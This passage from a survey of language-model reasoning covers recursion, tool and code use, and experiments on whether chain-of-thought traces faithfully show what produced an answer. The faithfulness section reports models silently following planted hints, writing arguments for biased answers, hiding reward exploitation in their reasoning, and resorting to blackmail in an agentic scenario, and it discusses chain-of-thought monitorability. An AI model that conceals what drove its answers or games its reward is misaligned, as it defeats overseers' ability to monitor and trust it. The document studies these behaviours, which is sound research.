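One apparently large gain at depth 1 is also doubtful. On a task that required classifying and counting entries, DeepSeek's score rose from 0% to 42.1%. Wang found that in the 0% run the model had worked out the answers but had not written them in the required format.

Theory also gives reason to expect recursion to help. In *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026), Yang, Srebro and Li prove that any computable problem has a recursive decomposition in which each call needs exponentially less context than a single long chain would. Like the theorems about chains of thought, this result shows that a good decomposition exists, but a model still has to find it.

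Yang, Li and colleagues (*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, 2026) tested what a model learns when it sees only its own subproblem. They trained small transformers to evaluate nested expressions, such as doubling 2, squaring the result and adding 1. One kind of model read the whole trace as it wrote. The other, a recursive model, opened a fresh context for each subproblem and returned only the answer. Both were almost perfect on traces no longer than those in training. On traces 25% to 50% longer, the model that read the whole trace scored 24.5% and the recursive model scored 99.3%.

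They attribute the difference to shortcuts. In training, the answer to an inner step sometimes happened to equal the final answer, so a model that could see the whole trace could learn to copy the inner answer. The recursive model could not see those values, so it had to learn the calculation. But its accuracy fell to 76.4% on traces more than five times as long as those in training, where some subproblems were also longer than any it had seen.

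## Handing steps to code and external tools

A small transformer can learn to evaluate nested expressions, but a Python interpreter does so without mistakes and with very little compute. If a model writes a step in a form that other software can run, it doesn't have to carry out the step itself. A controlling program copies the software's result into the model's context, and the model continues from there. The model still has to work out what to calculate or look up.

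### A calculator and a browser

Cobbe and colleagues trained models to use a calculator on GSM8K by adding annotations to the training text. People had written the solutions in plain English, and a script and a fine-tuned model then annotated many of the calculations. For example, a solution that says Beth's four batches of two dozen cookies make 8 dozen has `<<4*2=8>>` just before the 8. The model learns to write these annotations like any other text. At test time, Python calculates the number after the equals sign. If Python returns an error or takes too long, the model fills in the number itself.

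The tool only evaluates the expression the model writes, so an exact result doesn't help if the expression is wrong. In one problem, Bob divides $27,000 among three schools to buy books that cost $500 per hundred. A model with 6 billion parameters divided 27,000 by 500 to get 54, then divided 54 by 3 and answered 18 books per school. Both divisions are correct, but 54 is the number of hundreds of books, so each school gets 1,800 books.

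In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser. The model writes commands to search Bing, follow a link, find a phrase, scroll or quote a passage, and software carries them out. After each command, a new call to the model receives a written summary of the current state, including the question and the visible part of the page. The model has no other record of earlier steps. When the model stops browsing, a final call receives the question and the quoted passages and writes the answer.

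GPT-3 had not been trained on the command format, so Nakano and colleagues fine-tuned it on about 6,000 recordings of people using the same browser to answer questions. They also collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and used most of them to train a second model to rank answers. Their best system generated 64 answers to each question and returned the one the second model ranked highest. People preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted answers on Reddit 69% of the time.

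The quotations were partly meant to help people supervise the model, by letting them check a claim against a passage instead of researching it themselves. But the model chose the passages, so a reader couldn't tell from them whether it had left out a page that contradicted the claim.

### Writing the solution as a program

A calculator handles one expression at a time, and the model has to carry each result to the next step. In November 2022, *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) had the model write the whole solution as a Python program. Both used few-shot prompts that pair each example question with a short program. The model writes a program for the new question in one call, software runs it, and the output is normally the answer.

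One GSM8K question asks how much a bag marked at $140 costs after a 5% discount. With a chain of thought, Codex worked out that the buyer pays 95% of the price and answered 133, which is right. Gao and colleagues also tried a version with a price of almost four million dollars. The chain took the same steps, but it gave 95% of 3,921,772.0722 as 3,730,654.0682. The correct product is 3,725,683.47, so a sound plan led to an answer almost $5,000 too high. A program in their style would be:

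```
marked_price = 3921772.0722
discount = 0.05
answer = marked_price * (1 - discount)
```

Python does the multiplication, which prevents that error. The model still has to copy the price correctly, write 5% as 0.05 and subtract the discount instead of adding it.

In another of their questions, Python would not have corrected the answer. A box of 90 single-use contact lenses lasts Pete 45 days, and the question is what each pair costs if he buys two boxes at 10% off. With a box price of $5,451,440, Codex correctly reduced the price to $4,906,296, then divided by 180 and wrote 2,725,849. Python would have returned 27,257.20, which is also wrong because the expression divides the price of one box by the number of lenses in two. That gives half the price of a single lens, and a pair costs $109,028.80.

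These are the scores for Codex with the three kinds of prompt:

| Task | Answer only | Chain of thought | Program run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.7% | 65.6% | 72.0% |
| GSM-Hard (GSM8K with large numbers) | 5.0% | 23.1% | 61.2% |
| Colors and positions of objects in a row | 75.7% | 86.3% | 95.1% |
| Facts about penguins in a table | 71.1% | 79.2% | 93.3% |
| Working out dates | 49.9% | 64.8% | 76.2% |
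| Counting objects of one kind | 37.6% | 73.0% | 96.7% |
| Repeating words as instructed | 81.3% | 68.8% | 90.6% |

Half the numbers in GSM8K are whole numbers from 0 to 8, so Gao and colleagues made GSM-Hard by replacing one number in each question with a random number of up to seven digits. Chain-of-thought prompting lost about two thirds of its accuracy on the new questions, and generated programs lost much less. To find out why, the team compared 25 pairs of chains, each pair covering the small and large versions of one question. They judged the reasoning almost identical in 16 pairs, which suggests that most of the new failures were in the arithmetic. They counted generously, though, marking the chains for a question about contact lenses as identical even though the one for the small version forgot the discount.

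GSM-Hard also favors programs a little, because most of its answer key came from them. Gao and colleagues took programs that had answered the original questions correctly, changed a number in each and ran them again. They worked out only 50 answers by hand. A program that had been right by luck the first time would have put a wrong answer in the key, but they checked 25 programs and found no such case. Some of the changed questions also don't make sense. One describes a bumper car rink with 9,318,738 red cars and 75 cars in total, and asks how many are yellow.

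On ordinary GSM8K questions, voting among 40 samples cut the programs' lead over chains of thought from 6.4 points to 2.4, presumably because many arithmetic errors are random. With voting, programs scored 80.4% and chains of thought scored 78.0%.

Chen and colleagues compared programs with chains of thought whose equations were corrected by a calculator. On GSM8K, Codex scored 63.1% with chains alone, 65.4% with the calculator's corrections, and 71.6% when it wrote programs. The calculator could correct only the calculations that its software recognized in the text. Programs can also express calculations that are hard to write out in a chain. A short loop can repeat a calculation 50 times. For an interest rate that solves a cubic equation, the program can state the equation and have a Python library solve it.

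The biggest gains came on questions about financial reports, where numbers often run into the millions. Codex's score on one such test, FinQA, rose from 40.4% to 64.5%. GPT-4, a stronger model, also improved, from 92.0% to 97.2% on GSM8K and from 58.2% to 74.0% on FinQA.

On one set of multiple-choice questions, Chen and colleagues sometimes put the program's output into a second prompt. In one problem, two trains meet 2.05 hours after 11 AM, and the answer options are clock times. The model then received the question and the number 2.05, and had to convert the number to 1:03 PM.

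### Taking the interpreter away

The gain could come from running the code or from writing the reasoning as code. Gao and colleagues tested this by having Codex write the program and then the answer, without running anything. It scored 23.2% on GSM8K, compared with 72.0% when Python ran the program and 19.7% for direct answers. But their examples put the answer immediately after the program, so Codex had to work out the result without writing down any intermediate values. A chain of thought records a result at each step, so this test was harder than it needed to be.

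Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, ran a fairer comparison. Their models could reason in words about what the code would do before giving an answer. They used six models and 1,113 problems from 40 tasks, such as arithmetic, sorting and finding paths through networks:

| Method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Reasoning in ordinary language | 17.21% |
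| Writing code and working through it in words | 17.37% |
| Writing code and running it in Python | 48.84% |

Writing code made almost no difference to the score, but running it nearly tripled the score. On 33.1% of attempts, Python was right and the model's own working was wrong, while the reverse happened on 1.6%. All six models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, are small or old by current standards. The gap is probably smaller for strong reasoning models on short programs, since Meta's Code World Model correctly predicted the outputs of short functions 94% of the time by reasoning in words.

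The wording of the example programs also matters. When Gao and colleagues replaced variable names such as `money_left` with single letters in their examples, the GSM8K score fell from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the score for chains of thought. Adding comments that explained each line raised it to 69.0%. Descriptive names and comments don't change what Python computes, so they must help the model write the right program. The model also has to be good at code. An early version of GPT-3 scored 26.5% with chains of thought and 8.6% with programs.

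### Thoughts, actions and observations

A model that writes a whole program before running it can't adjust the program to what it finds. In *ReAct*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) had PaLM alternate between reasoning and looking things up. Their prompts contain a few examples in which each step has a thought, an action and an observation. The thought is only text. The action is a command to search for a Wikipedia article, find the next sentence that contains a phrase, or finish with an answer. Software runs the action and adds the result to the context as the observation. In the question-answering examples, an action follows every thought, so the model also takes an action at every step.

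On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different articles, ReAct scored 27.4%, slightly below the 29.4% for chain-of-thought prompting. On FEVER, which tests whether a model can tell if Wikipedia supports a claim, ReAct scored 60.9% and chain-of-thought prompting scored 56.3%. Combining the two methods worked better. One version sampled 21 chains of thought, took the most common answer, and used ReAct only when no answer appeared in at least half of the chains. This raised the FEVER score to 64.6%.

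Yao and colleagues also read 200 of the HotpotQA attempts, half of them successful. Among the failures, 56% of the chains contained made-up facts or reasoning, and none of the ReAct attempts did. But reasoning errors caused 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% for chains, and ReAct often got stuck repeating the same thoughts and searches. Another 23% of its failures happened because a search returned nothing useful. Among the successes, 14% of the chains and 6% of the ReAct attempts contained made-up material.

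Yao and colleagues report that ReAct beat systems with far more training data by 34 percentage points in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes that this success came from mixing thoughts with actions. The researchers varied the prompts and concluded that performance depended on how closely the examples resembled the task. Even replacing words with synonyms hurt performance.

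### Learning when to call a tool

Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Toolformer*, trained GPT-J to call tools without anyone labeling where a call would help. The tools were a calculator, a calendar, a Wikipedia search, a translator and a question-answering system. GPT-J first read ordinary web text and, following a few examples, suggested places to insert calls. Software ran the calls, and the team kept those whose results made the following words easier to predict. If *L* measures how badly the model predicts the next five tokens, with the nearest counting most, a call stays in the text when:

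$$\min\left(L_{\text{no call}},\; L_{\text{call without result}}\right)-L_{\text{call with result}}\;\ge\;\tau$$

The threshold τ differs between tools. Comparing with the call alone matters because the wording of a call can reveal the answer. In a sentence about the length of the Nile, a call that returned "6,853 km" just before the sentence gave that figure scored 2.08. In a sentence about 85 patients, or 23% of a group, a call that divided 85 by 23 scored −0.02. The filter isn't perfect, since a pointless search for "Fast train success" scored 0.92.

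The team then fine-tuned GPT-J on the text with the remaining calls in it. When the fine-tuned model writes a call, it stops where the result should appear. Software runs the tool and inserts the result, and the model continues. Fine-tuning raised GPT-J's score on MAWPS word problems from 9.9% to 44.0%, compared with 19.8% for the much larger GPT-3. With its calls switched off, the fine-tuned model scored 15.0%, so most of the gain came from the calculator.

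Toolformer's decoding rules partly determine when it calls a tool. Schick and colleagues started a call whenever the token that opens a call was among the ten most likely next tokens, instead of only when it was the most likely. On a test of factual knowledge, this raised the share of questions with a call from 40.3% to 98.1%. Under the stricter rule, the model tended to call tools on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, and the looser rule removed that selectivity. The researchers also allowed only one call per question, so the model couldn't use the output of one tool as the input to another.

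### Logic solvers

Arithmetic translates easily into Python, but logic puzzles often require trying out assumptions and ruling cases out. Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023), in *Logic-LM*, had the model state the problem in formal logic and left all the reasoning to a solver. One problem states that Karen binge-watches every popular Netflix show, that she downloads the shows she binge-watches and no others, and that she has not downloaded "Black Mirror". The question is whether "Black Mirror" is popular. GPT-4 wrote a formula for each statement, for example:

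$$\forall x\;\big(\text{NetflixShow}(x)\wedge \text{Popular}(x)\rightarrow \text{BingeWatch}(\text{karen},x)\big)$$

A theorem prover can work backward from the missing download to conclude that the show is not popular. The controlling program always sends the formulas to the solver, so the model doesn't choose whether to call it. If the solver can't parse the formulas, the program falls back on a chain of thought.

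| GPT-4 on | Chain of thought | Logic-LM | Problems whose formulas ran | Right when they ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (artificial puzzles) | 98.8% | 83.2% | 100% | 83.2% |
| ProofWriter | 68.1% | 79.7% | 99.0% | 79.6% |
| LogicalDeduction (putting objects in order) | 75.3% | 87.6% | 100% | 87.6% |
| FOLIO (puzzles written by experts) | 70.6% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 80.4% |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission tests) | 35.1% | 43.0% | 32.6% | 60.0% |

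On PrOntoQA, the solver ran every set of formulas, but a sixth of the answers were wrong, while GPT-4's ordinary chains of thought were right almost every time. A solver follows fixed rules, so the mistakes were presumably in the formulas. On the law school questions, two thirds of the answers came from the fallback, so the solver's guarantee doesn't apply to them.

Pan and colleagues also returned the solver's error messages to the model and asked for corrections. This raised the share of FOLIO problems the solver could run from 79.9% to 85.8%, but accuracy on those problems fell from 80.4% to 79.9%. Error messages can identify bad grammar, but not a grammatical formula with the wrong meaning. In one problem, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and placed Dan over Eve, and the solver accepted the formula.

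Faithful Chain-of-Thought, which Lyu and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves more of the reasoning to the model. According to the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), the model translates the question into a chain of symbolic steps, and a Python interpreter, a logic program or a planner runs them. The translation can lose facts that people take for granted, according to the survey. Suppose that a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and that Harry read *Walden*. If the question is whether Harry gained knowledge, a solver returns "uncertain" unless the model also writes that Harry is a person and *Walden* is a book.

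### What running the code guarantees

Pan and colleagues say their system's reasoning is sure to be faithful as long as the formulas are correct. That condition matters because the interpreter guarantees only the step from program to answer, and the program may misstate the question. A program still offers more than a chain of thought, because anyone can rerun it, or change a line and see how the answer changes.

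The model still has to translate the question into a program. Chen and colleagues examined 198 wrong answers to questions about financial tables and text. In 47% the program used the wrong values, in 33% it had the wrong logic, and in 15% it had both. They thought the other 5% were actually right. So almost all the errors that remain after Python takes over the arithmetic are errors of translation. *HyperLogic* (2026), a set of Chinese logic problems whose answers come from running code, had two models translate each problem independently and added audits and expert review. The paper still warns that both models may have misread a problem in the same way.

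A program can also run without errors yet contain none of the reasoning. For the bag at $140, the single line `answer = 133` is a valid program that gives the answer, but the model has already done the work elsewhere. Similarly, when Chen and colleagues gave the model no examples, it sometimes reasoned in comments, which Python ignores, instead of in code. They discouraged this by subtracting 2 from the score of the `#` token that opens a comment, which makes that token about a seventh as likely relative to other tokens.

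Most programs fall between these extremes. In one example that Gao and colleagues wrote, the question is how many vegetables are in a list that also includes a chair, two tables and three fridges. The program lists only the vegetables and their quantities, and Python adds the quantities to get 7. The harder part was deciding which items are vegetables, which happened before any code ran. A reader can check the program's list, but not how the model arrived at it.

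### Reasoning models with a sandbox

Current models combine long reasoning with repeated use of code. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) traces this approach back to program-aided and program-of-thoughts prompting. Developers later used reinforcement learning to train models that can run code, rewarding them for right answers. Coding agents build software in the same way, by repeatedly writing, running, testing and revising code.

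*Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes one setup in which the model writes either text or code at each turn. Text joins the context, while code runs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, which returns the output or an error message. Isolation matters because a model could write code that deletes files, a risk Chen and colleagues had handled by blocking extra imports. Variables stay in memory between runs, so the model can inspect an earlier calculation or build on it.

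Models differ in how often they run code. On competition math, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B ran code on 99.7% of problems and MiniMax-M2.7 on 66.4%. Both scored 99.2% on one competition and were within about a point of each other on two more. The researchers didn't report these models' scores without code, so the results don't show how much running code helped.

Letting the model see the output weakens the link between code and answer that Gao and colleagues relied on. In their method, the program's output was the final answer. A model in a sandbox reads the output and then writes its own answer, which may not follow from the code. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) sorts cases where a model's reasoning contradicts its code's result by which of the two the model accepted.

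Some tool calls contribute nothing to the answer. *CodeV* (2025) measured how often models that run code on images used it faithfully, meaning in a way that served the question. For one of them, Thyme, the rate was below 10% on both tests, partly because it rarely ran code and partly because many of its calls had no bearing on the question. The researchers blame training that rewards only the final answer, which lets a model take shortcuts. They trained their own model with an extra reward for faithful calls. On most tests, its rate of faithful use was at least 10 points higher than those of two other models, Pixel-Reasoner and DeepEyes, and its answers were about as accurate or better.

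## Tests of whether a reasoning trace shows what produced the answer

A sandbox can log every program a model runs, so a researcher can compare the log with the answer, but no such log exists for the computation inside a network as it writes a chain of thought. In 2022, Wei and colleagues thought a chain could suggest how a model had reached its answer, but they called a full account of the computation behind the answer an open question. Researchers have since studied that question mostly by changing the prompt or the chain and observing the effect on the answer.

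### Correct steps, used steps and missing influences

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) call a trace faithful only if its steps are correct, the answer depends on them, and the trace omits nothing that influenced the answer. If reversing a step doesn't change the model's answer, the answer didn't depend on that step.

One of their examples is the perimeter of a right triangle with shorter sides of 5 and 12 cm. The longest side is √(25 + 144) = 13 cm, so the perimeter is 30 cm. A model could handle the question in several ways:

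| What the model does | Steps correct | Answer depends on steps | Nothing left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalls that the answer is 30, then writes a perfect derivation | Yes | No | No |
| Miscalculates the longest side as 16, adds up the sides and answers 33 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Copies a wrong total of 32 from a note in the prompt into its last step, without mentioning the note | No | Yes | No |

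A reader can fill in only the first column from the trace. Filling in the second requires an experiment, and filling in the third requires knowing what influenced the model, so researchers usually plant an influence themselves.

Researchers have also documented silent corrections, in which a model fixes an error but its reasoning trace does not show how. In an example from Barez and colleagues, the model writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16, then uses 13 when adding up the three sides and gets the right perimeter.

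Creswell and Shanahan also included correctness in their definition of faithfulness, but most researchers leave it out. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, call an explanation faithful if it "accurately represents the reasoning process behind the model's prediction", a phrase they take from Jacovi and Goldberg.

### The answer is always (A)

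In 2023 Turpin and colleagues tested whether models mention a bias in the prompt. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 a few worked examples followed by new multiple-choice questions. In the biased version of the prompt, they reordered the options in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). They compared the models' answers under the biased and ordinary prompts, and read the reasoning chains to see whether the models mentioned the pattern.

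Barez and colleagues report that the models often picked the option in the favored position, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models never mentioned the order of the options in their reasoning. When the bias pointed to a wrong answer, they wrote detailed arguments for it.

Only the order of the options changed, so the test is strong evidence that the chains left something out. The models may still have used what they wrote, since the bias may have slanted the chain and the answer may then have followed from it. In that case, a reader would see the argument that led to the answer but not why the model argued that way, much as the selection model in the rhino puzzle gave no reason for picking the green rhino.

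Prompts with a planted pattern are unusual. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions. They asked models pairs of questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, and looked for cases where a model gave the same answer to both and justified it each time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered 16.3% of the pairs unfaithfully, ChatGPT-4o 7.0% and DeepSeek-R1 5.3%. Unfaithful reasoning therefore occurs without a planted bias, but much less often than the experiments with planted biases might suggest.

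### Cutting, spoiling and rewording the chain

Lanham and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, left the question alone and changed the chain. They used a model with 175 billion parameters, trained as an assistant, and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The chains averaged four sentences. Each of their four tests looks for a different way in which a chain can mislead:

| Test | What the team did to the chain | Sign of an unfaithful chain |
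|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut it off after each sentence and asked for the answer | The answer stays the same |
| Adding mistakes | Had another model put an error into one sentence, then let the first model continue from there | The answer stays the same |
| Paraphrasing | Had a model that couldn't see the question reword the beginning, then let the first model finish | Accuracy falls, so the exact wording carried hidden information |
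| Filler | Replaced all of it with dots | Accuracy beats direct answers, so the extra computation did the work |

In one algebra question, the model's answer clearly depended on its chain of thought. The model had to work out what share of a fictional people own at least four TVs, given that 30% own a TV and 24% of those owners have at least four. In the original chain, it multiplied the two percentages and got 7.2%. After researchers changed 24% to 20% in the chain, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and picked 4.67%.

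How often this happened varied greatly between tasks. The table's first two score columns show roughly the proportion of answers that changed, averaged over every point where the team cut or altered the chain.

| Task | Cut short | Mistake added | Accuracy without chain | Accuracy with chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra word problems (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic from a Chinese civil service exam (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
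| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 0.12 | 0.23 | 71% | 66% |
| Elementary science (OpenBookQA) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 82% | 84% |
| Easy grade-school science (ARC Easy) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Adding a chain of thought changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on the science questions. Relying more on the chain did not necessarily bring a larger gain in accuracy. On the logic questions, the model relied heavily on its chains, but they raised its accuracy by only one percentage point.

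Paraphrasing the reasoning left accuracy almost unchanged on nearly every task, so its exact wording probably carried no hidden information. Filler dots did not improve accuracy, which fits Wei and colleagues' result with LaMDA. Some recent models benefit from filler, so the finding about dots may not hold for them.

Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by how often writing a chain changed the model's answer. On seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than the one with 175 billion. On six of them, it also changed its answer more often than the smaller models, which were probably too weak to use a chain. On addition problems, whose difficulty the team could control, answers depended less on the chain as models grew and as the sums got easier.

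They suggest that people who need a faithful trace may have to choose a less capable model. But the pattern could equally mean that a large model can answer an easy question without the chain. The title of a 2024 paper that rechecked the result, *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, hints at that objection.

### Words the model did not write

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* (2024), asks readers to imagine a psychology experiment. The experimenter asks which language people mostly speak in Paris, then uses a machine to control your voice. You hear yourself say that Paris is in France and that everyone in France speaks Italian. You then start to say which language most people in Paris speak, but the machine switches off before you name it, and you finish the sentence yourself. If you say "French", the experimenter records you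 as unfaithful, because your answer didn't follow from "your" reasoning.

Adding a mistake to a chain likewise gives the model a step it would not have written, and the model may simply be right to ignore it. Because the altered chain is also unlike the text the model normally produces, the model's reaction may reveal little about chains it writes itself. Barez and colleagues, who are much more skeptical of chains, accept this point about edited text.

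nostalgebraist also argues that these tests ask a narrower question than people think. They check whether the answer is determined by the chain alone. On an easy question, a model may settle on the answer in one forward pass and then report the same thinking twice, in the chain and in the answer. That chain is accurate, but it fails the test. Conversely, a model could hide its real argument in its choice of words, and its answer would then depend entirely on a chain that misleads the reader. Paraphrasing is the only one of the four tests aimed at this.

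An unchanged answer is also ambiguous because networks often have several routes to the same result, and if a researcher blocks one, another can take over. In an example from Barez and colleagues, a model asked for √144 may simultaneously recall that 12 × 12 is 144, apply a method for finding square roots and match the question to similar ones. Deleting a step from the chain leaves the answer at 12, but this doesn't show whether the step contributed in the original run.

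To study only sentences the model might have written, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, have it write many continuations from the same point in a chain and select those with the property they want to study. On decision-making tasks, artificial edits had small and unstable effects compared with this resampling. They also applied it to scenarios in which a model acting on its own may resort to blackmail. Sentences about self-preservation had little effect on whether the model did so, which suggests that a stated motive may not be what drives an action.

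### Does the model mention the hint?

Most tests of reasoning models plant a hint. A researcher asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably caused the change, and a judge, usually another language model, reads the chain to see whether the model acknowledged it. The score is a simple fraction:

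$$\text{faithfulness rate}=\frac{\text{answers the hint changed, where the chain acknowledges the hint}}{\text{answers the hint changed}}$$

In 2025 Yanda Chen's team at Anthropic ran this test with six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints it had used about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. The chains that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that training with rewards for correct answers brought only modest gains, which then leveled off. When such training taught a model to exploit flaws in its reward, the model mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases.

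Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, with 498 questions. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged them 69.7% of the time on average, with a range from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size did almost nothing to predict its score, but the kind of hint mattered:

| What the hint said | Acknowledged |
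|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Tags next to the question list this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorized access | 79.4% |

Models mentioned hints that involved breaking a rule most often and hints that applied social pressure least often. Young cites a related result on 445 logic puzzles, where DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

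The measured rates at which models acknowledge hints depend heavily on method. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's study, 59% in a study by Chua and Evans, and 74.8% in Young's. Young thinks his more explicit hints, a possible update to the model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgment explain the gap from Anthropic's figure. The choice of judge also changes the scores for identical chains. Young's main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, gave an average of 69.7%, while a second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to three other models, gave 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the two methods gave 68.3% and 98.9%. The scores support the claim that models often omit hints, but not a precise rate for any one model.

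A keyword search found some acknowledgment of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. Young suspects that models suppress the information, but the gap may also exist because final answers are normally short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a person who reads only the answer usually won't learn about the hint.

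The usual score ignores every case where the model kept its original answer after a misleading cue was added. Meek and colleagues report in *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* that these cases make up 67% to 76% of the total. Earlier studies automatically counted them as faithful, but many models don't mention the cue in these cases either. Leaving it out may be reasonable if the cue had no effect, but the test can't show whether it did.

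### Bad explanations or incomplete ones

Barez and colleagues conclude from such results that a chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for a trustworthy interpretation of a model. They worry about how people use chains, and estimate that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using them also presented them as a way to interpret the model, including 16 of 42 papers on medical AI. A doctor who reads a sensible chain may trust a diagnosis that came from something irrelevant in the patient's record. Barez and colleagues would still use chains to communicate, but would not treat them as explanations without further checks.

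Some researchers think a reasoning trace can fail to show what produced the answer because the network computes many things in parallel, while a single line of text can follow at most one of them. One piece of evidence comes from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal computation as it added 36 and 59. The network combined ordinary addition with a kind of lookup table for sums of about that size. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. It gave that description after answering, so this case is weaker evidence about chains of thought that a model writes first and can use to reach its answer.

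Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, reply that the hint test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. Any summary of a large parallel computation has to leave things out, and so do people's accounts of their own decisions. They ran the hint test on three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and it marked at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful in every setting. They then applied two other tests to the chains that had failed.

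One test replaced the chain with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one, so those answers had depended on the chain. The other test adjusted the model's weights until the model had unlearned the content of one step, then repeated the question without a chain. For the smallest model, at least half of the chains that could be tested this way contained a step that changed the answer when unlearned.

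They also sampled many chains for each question and calculated the chance that at least one of several would mention the hint. With 16 chains and a hint from a Stanford professor, the chance was close to 90% for one model and below 50% for the other two. For hints in tags or in a pattern of black squares, extra samples barely raised the chance. Zaman and Srivastava take the rise with more samples as a sign that the chains are incomplete, but the evidence is modest. If each chain had an independent 13% chance of mentioning the hint, 16 chains would include at least one mention 89% of the time, but a person who read only one chain would see no mention 87% of the time.

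Both sides can accept most of these numbers. In the triangle example, a model that copies 32 from a note writes a step that determines its answer but leaves out where the step came from. Zaman and Srivastava emphasize that the step determines the answer, and Barez and colleagues emphasize that its source is missing. Which matters more depends on the reader's purpose. Someone looking for an error in a calculation needs the steps the model used, while someone checking whether something improper influenced a decision also needs to know what influenced the model.

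Nobody can directly observe the process that produced a model's answer, so no test can check a reasoning trace against it. Lanham and colleagues name this as a key limitation of their work, and it makes it hard to judge how much weight each test deserves. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that even the datasets built to supply a known answer are tied to particular tasks. Methods that train models to be more faithful improve one measure at a time, and the gains may not carry over to another.

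### Hints that take work to use

In most of these experiments, a model can use the hint without reasoning, because it only has to read that the answer is C. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that this explains many of the failures. When a chain merely justifies an answer the model already has, the text need not include the real cause of that answer. But a computation too long for one forward pass has to go through the written text.

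One test gave Gemini models graduate-level science questions with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The simple hint stated the wrong answer in a tag. The complex hint gave a rule for finding it, which was to add two numbers, divide by 4 and take the remainder, with 0 standing for A, 1 for B and so on. The numbers 23 and 3, for example, leave a remainder of 2, which means option C. The models often followed simple hints and frequently left this out of their reasoning traces. They rarely followed complex hints, and when they did, they often showed the calculation.

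*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families. It measured how often a model took the hinted option without acknowledging the hint, and subtracted how often the model chose that option without a hint. For simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 points for GPT-OSS-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. For complex hints, it was close to zero for most models, and GPT-5.5 fell to 5 points. The main exception was Qwen3.5-122B at 17 points, which had received a different kind of complex hint. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed complex hints fairly often, but almost always acknowledged them.

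The experiment can't distinguish a model that couldn't decode a hint from one that decoded it and chose not to use it. It also used only 60 questions per model. The team compared how well models decoded hints with and without a chain of thought, and found that the hints that required writing differed between models. Most models had to write something to multiply two long numbers and find the remainder after division by 4, but for Opus 4.8 writing added at most 12 points. GPT-6 Astra, which can follow ten chained lookups without writing anything, was not among the 11 models.

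METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) supports the same argument with a stricter setup. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen 3 235B clues to math problems they couldn't otherwise solve. The answers were whole numbers instead of multiple-choice options, which made guessing impractical, so a correct answer meant the model had used the clue. One of the 131 clues was a programmer's note that gave the answer as 4,002 plus the number of characters in a line of Latin. In 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning to use the clue, METR found only three in which the trace plausibly hid it.

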